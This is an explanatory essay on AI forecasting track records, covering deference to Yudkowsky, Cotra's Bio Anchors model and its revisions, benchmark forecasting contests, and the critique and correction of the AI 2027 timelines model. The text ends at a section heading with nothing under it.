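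LessWrong users returned to this question in 2025. Yudkowsky had once argued that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is tiny compared with the gap between a chimpanzee and the village idiot. Many readers took this to mean that AI would pass through the human range very quickly, and one user thought the slow progress of recent years had shown it to be plainly wrong. Yudkowsky answered that the stretch in question had taken less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, and that AI had arguably only reached the village idiot's level in 2024. Seven per cent of 75 years is about five years. That is fast compared with the history of AI, but it is far slower than the weeks or hours he had described to Hanson. Another user thought the original comparison was only about how much intelligence is possible, and had never been a forecast of speed. (Yudkowsky did better on the Mathematical Olympiad,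 where he won his bet with Christiano.)

### Innovators and reliable probabilities

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that Yudkowsky was one of the best few thinkers in the world on a very hard subject, and that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for original work. People with cleaner records, he said, have often avoided making big claims. He also saw the effective-altruist community's move towards Yudkowsky's views as better evidence than any of the examples.

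Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky was unusually innovative, but denied that this made his probabilities unusually reliable. The first person to take an unpopular theory seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it is true. Pioneers can become attached to their ideas, and some people are early because they are overconfident. By 2022 the community already took AI risk seriously and wanted to know whether the chance of disaster was closer to 5% or 99%.

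This distinction seems right to me, and Ngo partly accepts it, since he too thinks Yudkowsky is overconfident. He would correct for that but still give Yudkowsky's general outlook a lot of influence. He thinks deference is mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and that a grantmaker facing many other uncertainties will rarely change a decision because one probability is twice as high as it should be.

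Shah, who joined the discussion, thought far more than a factor of two was at stake. He had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at 99.99%. If the chance were that high, preventing extinction from a pandemic would matter in only one future in 10,000, because AI would kill everyone in the rest. If the chance were 50%, it would matter in half.

Most people who defer will fall somewhere in between. A donor who gives Yudkowsky's estimate 10% of the weight, and the 50% estimate the rest, should think that pandemic work matters in about 45% of futures. If she weights the two equally, the figure is about 25%. The result depends heavily on how much she trusts Yudkowsky, which is the question Garfinkel was trying to answer, and would barely change if Yudkowsky said 99.99% instead of 99%.

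Ngo preferred not to average probabilities. He would divide money and effort among the plans that different thinkers recommend, in proportion to how much he trusts each thinker. Shah found this reasonable, but pointed out that cutting one thinker's share from 50% to 30% would still redirect a fifth of the budget.

Most of the replies therefore don't undermine Garfinkel's conclusion, but he later admitted a weakness in it. Yudkowsky has thought about AI risk for longer than almost anyone and came up with many of the central arguments, which is some reason to trust him more. Garfinkel assumed, without doing much to show it, that Yudkowsky's misses are at least as strong a reason to trust him less. Giving Yudkowsky's forecasts the same weight as those of other people who have studied the subject is still a sensible default for a reader who can't assess the arguments, because nobody has shown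 that his probabilities are more accurate than theirs.

### How one estimate becomes many

One commenter thought people were forgetting Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, who had come to the subject much later than Yudkowsky and was about as pessimistic. Another replied that Soares's pessimism wasn't much independent evidence, because someone who disagreed with Yudkowsky would have been unlikely to get the job.

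The same problem affects forecasts of when AGI will arrive. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022), Sam Clarke suspected that few people who quoted a timeline had worked it out themselves. They might be treating each other's views as independent when they were all relying on the same ten or so people.

Treating repeated opinions as independent evidence can make a newcomer far too confident. Suppose she thinks AGI by 2035 is as likely as not, and then five friends tell her it will happen. If each has studied the question separately, and each is twice as likely to say this if it is true as if it is false, their agreement favours AGI by 2035 by 32 to 1, and she should be 97% sure. If four of the friends are only repeating the fifth, the ratio is 2 to 1 and she should be 67% sure. Garfinkel calls this kind of copying a deference cascade. Deference also makes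 a group's views look more settled than they are. If each member moves halfway towards the group's average, their disagreement halves, even though nobody has learned anything new about AI.

Ngo worried that criticism like Garfinkel's would worsen cascades of deference. Some people state what their own reasoning suggests, while others first adjust towards what everyone else thinks, which usually makes them sound more sensible. If readers defer to the second group, they are relying on people who are themselves deferring, and those who do the original thinking lose influence. A forecaster can reduce this problem by giving two numbers, one from her own reasoning and one adjusted for other people's views.

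### Whom do people defer to?

In October 2022, 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong said whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on AI timelines. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke and McCaffary, 2023) reports that the two most common answers were the respondents themselves and Ajeya Cotra, the Open Philanthropy researcher behind the biological-anchors forecast. Each came up at least twice as often as any other answer. Yudkowsky, Kokotajlo, Christiano and Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, came next, each named at least about twice as often as anyone below them. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third changed the order slightly but left the same people at the top.

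Clarke and McCaffary put Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the biological-anchors report in a single cluster because their views rest on similar assumptions or arguments. A respondent who named Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano was therefore getting something much closer to one opinion than to three.

The survey probably understates how much people defer. Anyone could answer it, so it may have attracted people who had their own timelines and were happy to share them. Respondents also had to decide how much work made a view independent, and a commenter suggested that some would be reluctant to admit, even to themselves, that they had no view of their own. Clarke suspected that some of the people named less often were themselves deferring to those named more often. Another commenter admitted that even when they thought they had their own view, it was heavily influenced by Cotra's forecast of 2040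 or 2050 and Kokotajlo's of five to seven years.

The survey covered only dates, so its results don't show how many people defer to Yudkowsky about the danger itself. On dates, he had less influence than Cotra, whose forecast put AGI decades away.

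## What became of the forecasts that expected slower progress?

Cotra's forecast came from a draft report, usually called "Bio Anchors", that she posted on LessWrong in September 2020. She defined transformative AI as software that would speed up the growth of the world economy about tenfold, to 20–30% a year. At that rate, the economy would double in under four years. She thought there was a 15% chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2036, and her median estimate was about 2050.

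### How the model works

Cotra first estimated how many arithmetic operations it would take to train such an AI with the methods of 2020. Nobody knew, so she took several reference points, or anchors, from biology. One is the computation a human brain does as a person grows up. If a brain does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, it does about 10²⁴ in thirty years. Another is the total computation done by the nervous systems of all animals over the whole of evolution.

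The most important anchors start from a neural network roughly as large as a brain. The compute needed to train it is the number of operations it performs per second of experience, times the number of training examples, times the length of each example in seconds. A language model's predictions can be checked after every word, so its examples last about a second. If a model has to learn a whole new skill before its performance can be judged, each example might last hours, and training takes thousands of times as much compute. Cotra considered lengths from seconds to years.

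She then projected three trends: how much companies would spend on their largest training run, how fast computing would get cheaper, and how fast better algorithms would reduce the computing needed for a given result. From these she estimated when a company could first afford each anchor's requirement. Cotra weighted the anchors by how plausible she found them, which gave her a probability for every year.

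Yudkowsky attacked the report in a 2021 essay, "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works". He thought the anchors had nothing to do with what AGI would need. He also expected researchers to find methods too new to be treated as a more efficient use of the same computing power, much as nobody in 1900 could have built a working aeroplane by spending more. He argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, people would look hard for better ones and probably find them sooner. Scott Alexander reviewed the argument in 2022 under a more hesitant title, "Biological Anchors: A Trick That Might Or Might Not Work".

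### Cotra's revision

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040 and raised her probability for 2036 from 15% to 35%. Her main reason, given in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), was that her threshold had been too high. She had been imagining an AI that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially science. She now thought that automating most AI research would be enough, because the automated researchers would soon build the rest. If an AI scientist is ten years of work away, and automated researchers make that work ten times faster, it takes one year.

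Cotra also expected shorter training examples, because an AI that only has to speed up AI research may not need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. She gave more weight to simply scaling up language models, with examples of about one second instead of the 32-second average in her old "short" anchor. She had also underestimated by a factor of nearly ten how much computing a dollar bought in 2020. Faster progress on benchmarks than forecasters expected ranked low among her reasons for revising her forecast.

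A commenter rightly asked whether she still assumed that algorithms took 2.5 years to double in efficiency, since newer data suggested one year.

### Which inputs were wrong?

In 2023 Tom Davidson published an updated model that allowed for AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. John Crox later compared its inputs with data that Epoch had collected since 2020. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander used the comparison to work out what had gone wrong with Cotra's forecast. Cotra and Davidson were nearly right about spending and the price of computing, so they had more or less predicted the boom in data centres. But they expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, when they actually became about 3 times as efficient.

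Cotra had warned readers that she had spent the least time on this input. Her main source was a 2020 paper, which found that the computing needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, had halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower halving time of about 2.5 years, because she thought researchers would make slower progress on a task they couldn't yet measure. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and by then matching AlexNet was an easy task.

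Alexander estimates that effective computing (the amount of computing, adjusted for better algorithms) had to grow by a factor of about 10¹² in the model. If it grows by a factor of g each year, that takes roughly 12/log₁₀ g years.

| Assumption | Growth per year | Years needed | Arrival, from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's and Davidson's inputs | 3.6× | 22 | 2042 |
| Same, with the AlexNet rate left unadjusted | 4.7× | 18 | 2038 |
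| Same, with algorithmic progress of 3× | 8.3× | 13 | 2033 |
| Epoch's data for all inputs | 10.7× | 12 | 2032 |

These aren't Cotra's own dates, because her model used a range of requirements instead of one. Correcting the rate of algorithmic progress alone accounts for nine of the ten years between the first row and the last. About four of those nine years come from her cautious adjustment and the other five from the choice of source. By contrast, a tenfold error in the estimate of how much computation AGI needs would move the date by less than two years at the growth rate she expected.

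The anchors therefore mattered less than their critics thought. More than 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor comes from nematodes, which are tiny worms. Alexander says this hardly affects the result, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out and the most plausible one gives nearly the same date alone. *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* (2026), a LessWrong post, compares his argument to defending an economist whose forecast averages out to something sensible but includes a chance of the Second Coming at one extreme and of generous aliens at the other. Anyone who saw those extremes would doubt the rest of the forecast too. That suspicion is fair, but Crox's comparison, which showed one very bad input among several good ones, is a better test of the rest.

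When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, the model predicted AGI in 2030. Alexander takes this as a point in favour of the method. But 2030 is itself a forecast, and his evidence for it is that it fits what other forecasters now believe, many of whom had read Cotra.

Two critics came closest to finding the real mistake. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that a complicated model can depend on one or two weak inputs, but mentioned algorithmic progress only briefly. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra expected. He also called the model overconfident because it used single values where it should have used distributions.

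Yudkowsky's record here is mixed. Alexander points out that no new paradigm has replaced deep learning and that progress has mostly followed measurable trends. The LessWrong post counts test-time compute (letting a model work longer before it answers) as the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. One commenter replied that this soon costs more than hiring a person, so it can't do much to replace growth in training. Yudkowsky's broader argument, that some development or other would bring the date forward from the 2050s, seems right so far.

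### Steinhardt's contest

Forecasters who predict benchmark scores find out much sooner how they did. In August 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind, with $5,000 in prizes for each of four benchmarks. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI would have reached by 30 June in each of the next four years. These are the results for 2022:

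| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (with images altered to fool the AI) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The first two results fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. After one year, AI scored almost as high on the MATH benchmark as the forecasters had expected for 2025. Google published that result on the last day of the forecast period, so the forecast would have looked much more accurate if the company had waited until July.

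Steinhardt thought most machine-learning researchers would have done worse than the forecasters, whose predictions of rapid progress had surprised him in 2021. The forecasters' average payout was only about $20 per question, so perhaps they hadn't tried very hard. But he had also paid the Samotsvety team about $2,500 to forecast MATH scores for 2026, and the 2022 result was already around the 75th percentile of that forecast. He concluded that AI's abilities were advancing faster than forecasters expected while its robustness lagged, which worried him.

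The next year Steinhardt added his own forecasts to the comparison. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he ranked himself and Metaculus roughly equal at the top, followed by the AI experts from FRI's tournament, then its superforecasters, with Hypermind last. He was judging his own forecasts, and the ranking rested on two benchmarks. The tournament had not collected forecasts for 2023, so he compared its 2024 forecasts with newer ones from Metaculus rather than with actual results. He also became more optimistic about experts, who seemed to forecast better when they wrote down probabilities than when they spoke casually.

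Forecasters don't always underestimate AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast was almost exactly right for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (40% forecast, 40.7% actual). It was too high for the coding test SWE-bench Verified (88% forecast, 80.9% actual) and too low for the cybersecurity test Cybench (62% forecast, 82% actual).

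### What a surprising score says about AGI

The MATH result is strong evidence against the 12.7% forecast but much weaker evidence against a forecast of AGI in 2050, because an AI can do well in exams long before it can run a company. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2050 a 50% chance. If she thinks the MATH result was twice as likely if AGI is coming by then as if it isn't, she should raise her estimate to 67%. If she thinks the result was equally likely either way, she should keep her estimate at 50%.

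Cotra had trouble deciding what her model implied about near-term benchmark scores. She compared the problem to asking how good a mouse would be at coding if people had bred mice to code for thousands of years. She treated the surprising benchmark results as some evidence for an earlier date and admitted that she might be giving them too little weight.

Cotra has since underestimated AI again, this time in a forecast only months ahead. In January 2026 she predicted that by December the best AI would complete software tasks that take a person 24 hours, with a 50% success rate. By February Claude Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) raised her guess for December to over 100 hours. As before, her main mistake was assuming too slow a growth rate. She had used a rule of thumb of two doublings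 a year, based on the long-run trend, whereas the 2025 trend alone would have given a forecast of 54 hours.

In August she went through ten other predictions in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). She had given AI about an 80% chance of managing each of five easier tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones, which implies around five successes. With more than four months left, AI had clearly managed two of the easier tasks (finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad) and probably a third. It had also found mathematical results good enough for a top journal, though perhaps without being able to write them up well. No AI was close to organising a wedding for 100 guests.

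Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted. But she didn't think she had to raise her probability of an intelligence explosion, partly because she had picked tasks that are easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI.

### The dispute over Open Philanthropy's beliefs

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, published on 20 December, Yudkowsky (2025) accused Open Philanthropy and many effective altruists, especially in Oxford, of letting bad forecasts control their funding and of promoting those forecasts at the expense of saner ones. His examples were Cotra's median and Carlsmith's 5% risk of catastrophe. He recalled staff telling him that these figures represented the funder's view and would affect MIRI's chances of a grant. He compared the funder to a man in an expensive suit on a sinking ship who tells the passengers that,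 by his own analysis, it has a 10% chance of sinking within the week.

Yudkowsky asked people who had been there to correct him, but said that evidence that dissenters had been free to speak would not count. He asked whether, before ChatGPT came out, anyone with shorter timelines or higher risk estimates had controlled substantial money or had the funder's reputation behind them.

The philosopher Toby Ord answered with forecasts from 2017, when eight staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute independently drew probability curves for when AGI would arrive. Their medians ranged from 2024 to 2079, with 2034 in the middle. The philosopher William MacAskill added that people around Open Philanthropy generally seemed to expect AGI sooner than Cotra's report did. This is good evidence of what people in Oxford believed, but it doesn't show who controlled the funding.

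In the LessWrong version of the thread, a commenter who seemed to know the staff's thinking had the impression that most of the funder's AI safety grants had been aimed at scenarios with AGI in under 30 years and a risk above 10%, because staff thought they could do more good there. That is close to what Yudkowsky had asked for, but a breakdown of the grants would be stronger evidence.

His charge about publicity had better support. Another commenter remembered a private talk in 2018 by people close to Open Philanthropy, who took short timelines seriously but demanded confidentiality. They feared that speaking openly would persuade others that AI was important without persuading them that it was dangerous. If this was common, outsiders saw Cotra's forecast of 2050 but never heard the earlier dates that people discussed in private.

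Owen Cotton-Barratt, another participant, saw the reports as earnest attempts to reason in public. Yudkowsky agreed that they were earnest, but thought their writers had ended up believing what suited their funders and friends. The inputs to Cotra's model give that charge only limited support. She would have reached a late date from the AlexNet paper even without her cautious adjustment. She also forecast a $1 billion training run for 2025, whereas the superforecasters in FRI's tournament later expected only $100 million by 2030. Still, the model left plenty of room for judgement. Kokotajlo changed its inputs to ones he found more plausible and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky took this to mean that people start with an intuition and then arrive at numbers that match it. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people often fit models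 to what they already believe.

Others doubted that Cotra had been wrong. Matthew Barnett pointed out that she had forecast when economic growth would reach 20–30% a year, and he still thought a median of about 2050 was reasonable. A LessWrong commenter argued that Yudkowsky's public remarks implied that AI would kill everyone by about 2028–2030, so Cotra's forecast might yet turn out closer than his. Yudkowsky said his position had been that nobody knew, and that he had called her date too late only because people insisted he say whether it was too early or too late.

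### Did the slow forecasters get off lightly?

In her 2022 update, Cotra wrote that for two years she had constantly heard that her timelines were too long, and almost never that they were too short. Most economists and machine-learning researchers would probably have said they were too short, and she admitted she had been less curious about their objections than she should have been. In 2026, rationalists and effective altruists were still arguing about her mistakes.

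The Hypermind forecasters and the tournament's superforecasters seem to have been criticised less than forecasters who expected faster progress. People mostly treated their misses as evidence about AI, and seldom as a reason to distrust the forecasters. This is only an impression, since nobody has counted the criticism of each group.

Newspapers have a reason to pay more attention to forecasts that predict AGI too early. A missed forecast for 2027 is easy to report when the year ends, whereas a median of 2050 will look wrong before 2050 only if AGI arrives first. Critics who want to find errors in a slow forecast sooner have to check the growth rates behind it, as Crox did.

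## What was wrong with the AI 2027 timelines model, and how did its authors respond?

A forecast of AGI within a few years depends on growth rates too, and critics can check those long before the predicted date. The AI Futures Project published the AI 2027 story in April 2025, along with the code for its timelines model. In June, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a critique almost as long as the model's own write-up. He had planned to ignore AI 2027 and wait for its predictions to fail, but he changed his mind after almost a million people visited the website within weeks and he saw some readers base life decisions on it.

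The model estimates when a superhuman coder will arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. In the AI 2027 scenario, this happens in March 2027. AI then takes over AI research, so a delay to the coder delays everything after it.

### Two ways to date a superhuman coder

The main forecasters, Eli Lifland and METR's Nikola Jurkovic, used two methods. The simpler one, time horizon extension, starts from METR's measurements. In early 2025 the best AI had a time horizon of 15 minutes, meaning it succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a person that long. Each forecaster chose the horizon he thought an AI would need to count as a superhuman coder. Jurkovic chose 1.5 months, and Lifland chose 10 years to allow for the limits of METR's tests. The model calculates when AI will reach that horizon and adds a few months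 for it to become cheap and fast enough. It then moves the date earlier, because AI will increasingly speed up AI research.

The result depends heavily on how quickly the horizon grows. The forecasters' central estimate was that it was doubling every 4.5 months. They gave a 45–50% chance to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long, and 40–45% to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The remaining 10% went to slower growth. (Even the "exponential" version becomes faster than exponential once AI speeds up research. Titotal thought the write-up should have made this clear, and the team has since added it.)

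The forecasters preferred their second method, benchmarks and gaps. It starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research tasks. It then extends the time horizon to a lower threshold and adds time for the remaining gaps between that AI and a superhuman coder, such as coping with more complex software. With Lifland's inputs, the first method gave a median of August 2027 and the second gave December 2028.

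### A curve that reaches infinity

Titotal's main objection was to the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, n doublings take

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. The horizon therefore doubles infinitely many times in under four years, and becomes infinite around January 2029. After t months it is 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^−6.58, which is not a real number once t passes 45. When titotal calculated the horizon for 2030, he got −2542 − 11372i.

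The starting horizon doesn't affect the 45-month limit at all. The table shows how long three climbs take, counting 2,000 working hours to a year and leaving out any speed-up from AI doing research:

| Climb | Doublings | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes to 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes to 10 years (Lifland) | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
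| 15 nanoseconds to 10 years | 52 | 234 months | 45 months |

If the doubling time stays constant, choosing Lifland's threshold instead of Jurkovic's delays the forecast date by more than two years. On the superexponential curve the delay is eight months, so a large disagreement about what a superhuman coder needs hardly affects the date.

A Reddit user, mambo-12345, ran the model's real code with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, at which an AI can't do anything useful. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, and the median only moved to 2035. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi accepted that this showed something was wrong, since nobody would give a 5.8% chance to a superhuman coder in 2025 if AI had a 15-nanosecond horizon. He thought it mattered little in practice, because the forecasters always started the model at 15 minutes.

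The AI Futures Project replies, more convincingly, that the doubling time depends on how capable AI already is, so someone who lowers the starting time horizon must also lengthen the first doubling time. Under this rule, an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would need about 16 years for its first doubling and about 160 years to reach 15 minutes. The Reddit user got a silly result because they changed only one of two linked inputs.

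That lets the curve pass the nanosecond test, but the 10% still needs to be justified. If each doubling takes 8% less time than the last, the limit is 56 months, and if it takes 15% less, the limit is 30 months. The original model used exactly 10% in every superexponential run, and titotal found no explanation for the choice. Lifland let the number vary in a revision that May.

Adding more uncertainty to the inputs, as Titotal and Zvi both wanted, wouldn't necessarily have made the forecast more cautious. A commenter on the critique pointed out that nearly all the superexponential runs finish before the exponential ones. If each type makes up 45% of all runs, the overall median falls at the point where the fastest ninth of the exponential runs have finished. Widening the uncertainty about exponential growth makes those runs finish even sooner, which makes the median earlier.

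### Does the model reproduce the past?

Titotal tested the model's estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research by doing a backcast, which means running the model backwards and comparing the result with what happened. According to the backcast, progress in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022. The write-up included Jurkovic's own estimate that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3–30%.

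The cause was a bug in how the code increased the speed of AI research. The model starts with research going 1.1 times as fast as it would without AI, and with Lifland's inputs this multiplier reaches 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. The code made the whole multiplier grow by a constant proportion, so halfway there it was √(1.1 × 8.5), or about 3.1. Lifland had meant only the part above 1 to grow this way, from 0.1 to 7.5, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or about 1.9, at the halfway point. The bug made research much too fast in the middle of the forecast. When the model was run backwards, the bug also took the multiplier below 1, as if older AI systems had slowed researchers down.

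Titotal had also found that the superexponential curve fitted METR's past measurements badly. With the bug fixed, it fits much better, though the exponential curve fits worse. The team admits the good fit was largely luck, because nobody had run a backcast before publication.

Even a good fit wouldn't have shown that the curve was right. METR had only 11 data points, and titotal fitted two curves to them, each with three adjustable parameters. One was AI 2027's superexponential curve without the research speed-up, and the other was his own, which accelerates more gently. They were almost indistinguishable over the past, but by 2030 the first gave an infinite time horizon and the second gave a few months. Lifland replied that titotal's curve felt less plausible to him. He may be right, but the data don't show which curve is correct.

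Titotal then drew six curves, none of which he endorsed, to show how many futures someone could defend with a plausible story about the same data:

| Assumption | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time than the last | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential curve, with Jurkovic's inputs | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Constant doublings at the pace of 2024–25 | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
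| Titotal's gentler acceleration | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| Constant doublings at METR's long-run pace | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth that levels off at 10 hours | never | never |

Zvi saw this spread as the reason to make a forecast with wide uncertainty. He has a point, but the original model gave little or no weight to several of these curves. The table also limits what sceptics can conclude from the critique, because METR's long-run trend reaches even Lifland's demanding threshold by 2035 without any acceleration. However, an AI could pass METR's tests on tasks of that length and still be a poor engineer.

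### The benchmark fit that never entered the code

For the second method, the write-up showed an S-shaped curve through AI's scores on RE-Bench and used it to estimate when AI would reach 1.5, roughly the best human's score. An S-curve levels off at a ceiling, which is very hard to estimate from early data, and the forecasters assumed a ceiling of 2.0. When titotal used software to estimate the ceiling from the data instead, the result was barely above the scores AI had already reached, which would mean AI never reaches 1.5. Neither he nor the team believed this, and the team pointed out that the reference solutions score 1.0. His objection was that the forecasters' ceiling came from their own assumption rather than from the data.

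He then found that the code didn't contain the curve. Jurkovic and Lifland had each entered their own range of dates instead. The curve gave an 80% chance that AI would reach 1.5 between early 2026 and early 2027. Jurkovic's 80% range ran from August 2025 to November 2026, and Lifland's from September 2025 to January 2031.

Titotal at first wrongly wrote that the write-up had left these ranges out, and called this a clear falsehood. They were in a table he had missed, so he corrected the post and apologised. He still thought most readers would assume the curve fed into the model. Lifland answered that the curve had "informed" the ranges, and that two forecasters couldn't have got different ranges by copying the same curve. A careful reader could have worked that out but shouldn't have had to, and Lifland has added a sentence to explain it.

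The later steps relied even more heavily on judgement. The forecasters estimated each remaining gap directly, and together these gaps added about 24.5 months, compared with about 18 months for the horizon step. At least one gap estimate was inconsistent with the rest of the model. It assumed that the horizon was still doubling every three months, when the superexponential curve implied a doubling time of about 1.3 months by then. Zvi, who defended much of the model, suggested using such steps to guide a forecaster's intuition and leaving them out of the final calculation. The AI Futures Project later dropped the RE-Bench step from its model, saying it was partly left over from a version that predated METR's time horizons.

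### The published graph

AI 2027's website illustrated its forecast with a graph of past AI systems' time horizons and a curve rising to the superhuman coder of March 2027. The caption said that each doubling of the time horizon got 15% easier. Titotal noticed that the model used 10%, and Lifland confirmed that the model hadn't produced the curve. He had drawn a simplified one to give a rough idea of the story's trajectory. The graph also put the latest AI system at 30 minutes instead of 15 and left out the two oldest.

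This mattered because Scott Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo had posted versions of the graph with newer AI systems added and presented the match as evidence for their forecast. Kokotajlo did say it was far too early to be sure. One LessWrong commenter called the graph deceptive and worried that the mathematics made the scenario more credible while having little to do with it. Kokotajlo replied that drawing a real run of the model would have taken more time, and that the simplified curve had seemed close enough given the uncertainty.

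Lifland compared the curve with actual runs of the model that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, and found that it lay at the edge of their range. The team later found another bug that made the curve's time horizon rise too quickly in 2025. These errors weakened the team's case, because a typical run of the model was lower in 2025 and the new AI systems would have been above the forecast rather than on it. This makes deliberate deception unlikely. But the comparison they posted still didn't test the model, and a few fast results are evidence about the current pace of doubling, not about whether doublings will keep getting shorter.

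### From "least bad" to a two-year correction

Lifland first replied in a comment in June 2025, speaking for Kokotajlo too. He accepted several mistakes and offered titotal $500 for finding them. But he called the model the "least bad" one available and said superhuman coders by 2027 remained a serious possibility. His revised model from May already had medians of 2029 and 2030, but still gave a roughly 25–40% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027. He also said the critique wouldn't significantly move the team's overall median, but later edited the comment to say it plausibly would.

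By December 2025 the team had written a much longer response. Fixing the bug in the research speed-up moved the median of the time-horizon method by nine months. Another critic, Peter Johnson, had also received $500. Together, all the fixes that he and titotal had prompted, plus a few small ones of the team's own, moved the median with Lifland's inputs from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

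In April 2025, the model should have put the median 55 months away instead of 28. The correction is very large, and the team's first guess about its size was wrong. Their other claim still held, since a 30% chance of something this important by the end of 2027 would be serious. The model's purpose was to forecast the date, which weakens Zvi's earlier argument that the critique challenged only "the price", meaning the date, and not the basic findings.

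The team calls errors like this normal in a young field, and points out that correcting Tom Davidson's model moved its forecast date by about a decade. This is a fair defence of the forecasters, but it is also a reason for readers to trust all such models less until somebody has tried hard to find their flaws.

### Why the team still expects faster doublings

The AI Futures Project now gives superexponential growth more weight than the 45% it had in Lifland's original model. None of the original write-up's four arguments for such growth was strong. One was that companies used to wait longer before releasing their AI systems. Titotal showed that this is evidence against superexponential growth. If a company finishes one system seven months before release and the next, released two years later, one month before, it finished them 30 months apart, so progress was slower than the release dates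 suggest. Lifland removed the argument, and the team now agrees that the recent speed-up in METR's data, another of the four, is weak evidence.

Their main argument starts from how METR defines a time horizon. A task's length is the time it takes a person, so an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon. If companies can build such an AI with a finite amount of computing power and better algorithms, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

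Titotal found an infinite horizon absurd, because even an immortal programmer would get a great deal done in a thousand years. A commenter replied that the AI would also get a thousand years, so it would only need to match the programmer. The team also requires the AI to be as fast as a person. To see whether that is possible, Lifland imagines human programmers running at 100 times normal speed. If a normal programmer has a 2% chance of completing some very long task, a sped-up one can try a hundred times and has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), provided she can tell when she has succeeded. He admits that an AI's success rate might still fall below 80% on long enough tasks, which would make its horizon finite, but he thinks this is less likely.

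The argument is reasonable, but it gives little reason to expect faster growth during the years the model has to forecast. Growth could stay exponential until AI handles ten-year tasks and speed up only after that. By then Lifland's superhuman coder would already exist, so the acceleration would come too late to affect its date. The team grants that this is conceivable but doubts that the change would be so abrupt.

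Their second argument, which concerns an earlier range, is that further doublings come easily once an AI has the skills that long tasks require. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mainly takes more specialised knowledge, while going from one-year to two-year tasks takes the ability to plan, split up work, and notice and correct mistakes. The team thinks these skills carry over from one long task to another. Zvi agrees, and says that someone who can sustain an effort for a year has solved most of the problems of sustaining it for ten.

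Titotal doubts this even for people, since an amateur can get through a week's work with tutorials, while a year-long project needs someone with years of experience. He is more doubtful about AI, which has far fewer examples of long projects to learn from. He also calculated that near the end of the curve, AI goes from thousand-year tasks to ten-thousand-year tasks in about five weeks, even without the speedup from AI doing research, which the model counts separately. He asked what could possibly change so much in that time.

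That jump happens far beyond either forecaster's threshold, but a similar problem arises between the two thresholds. On the curve, AI goes from Jurkovic's 1.5-month tasks to Lifland's 10-year tasks in about eight months. Even at thirty times human speed, an AI would need four months to do a ten-year task, so developers would have time for about two rounds of practice. The AI would have to learn nearly everything from shorter tasks. It might manage this if the team is right about how well planning skills carry over to longer tasks, but nobody has measured how well they do.

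Lifland made an honest attempt to check the curve against his own judgement, though this compared one set of intuitions with another. He estimated how hard each doubling would be without looking at what his answers implied, and concluded that the curve was too aggressive at short horizons. He expects most of the acceleration to begin somewhere between tasks of a few weeks and tasks of a few months. He looked for a better formula but found none as simple, so he kept the old one, with each doubling taking about 8% less time than the one before.

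New data won't settle the question quickly either. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had an 80% time horizon of 26 minutes. The doubling time this implies depends on which of two legitimate starting points is used. It is about seven months counting from the release of the 15-minute system that February, which supports the slow trend, and about four months counting from the timelines model's publication in April, which supports the fast one.

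### Is a weak model better than none?

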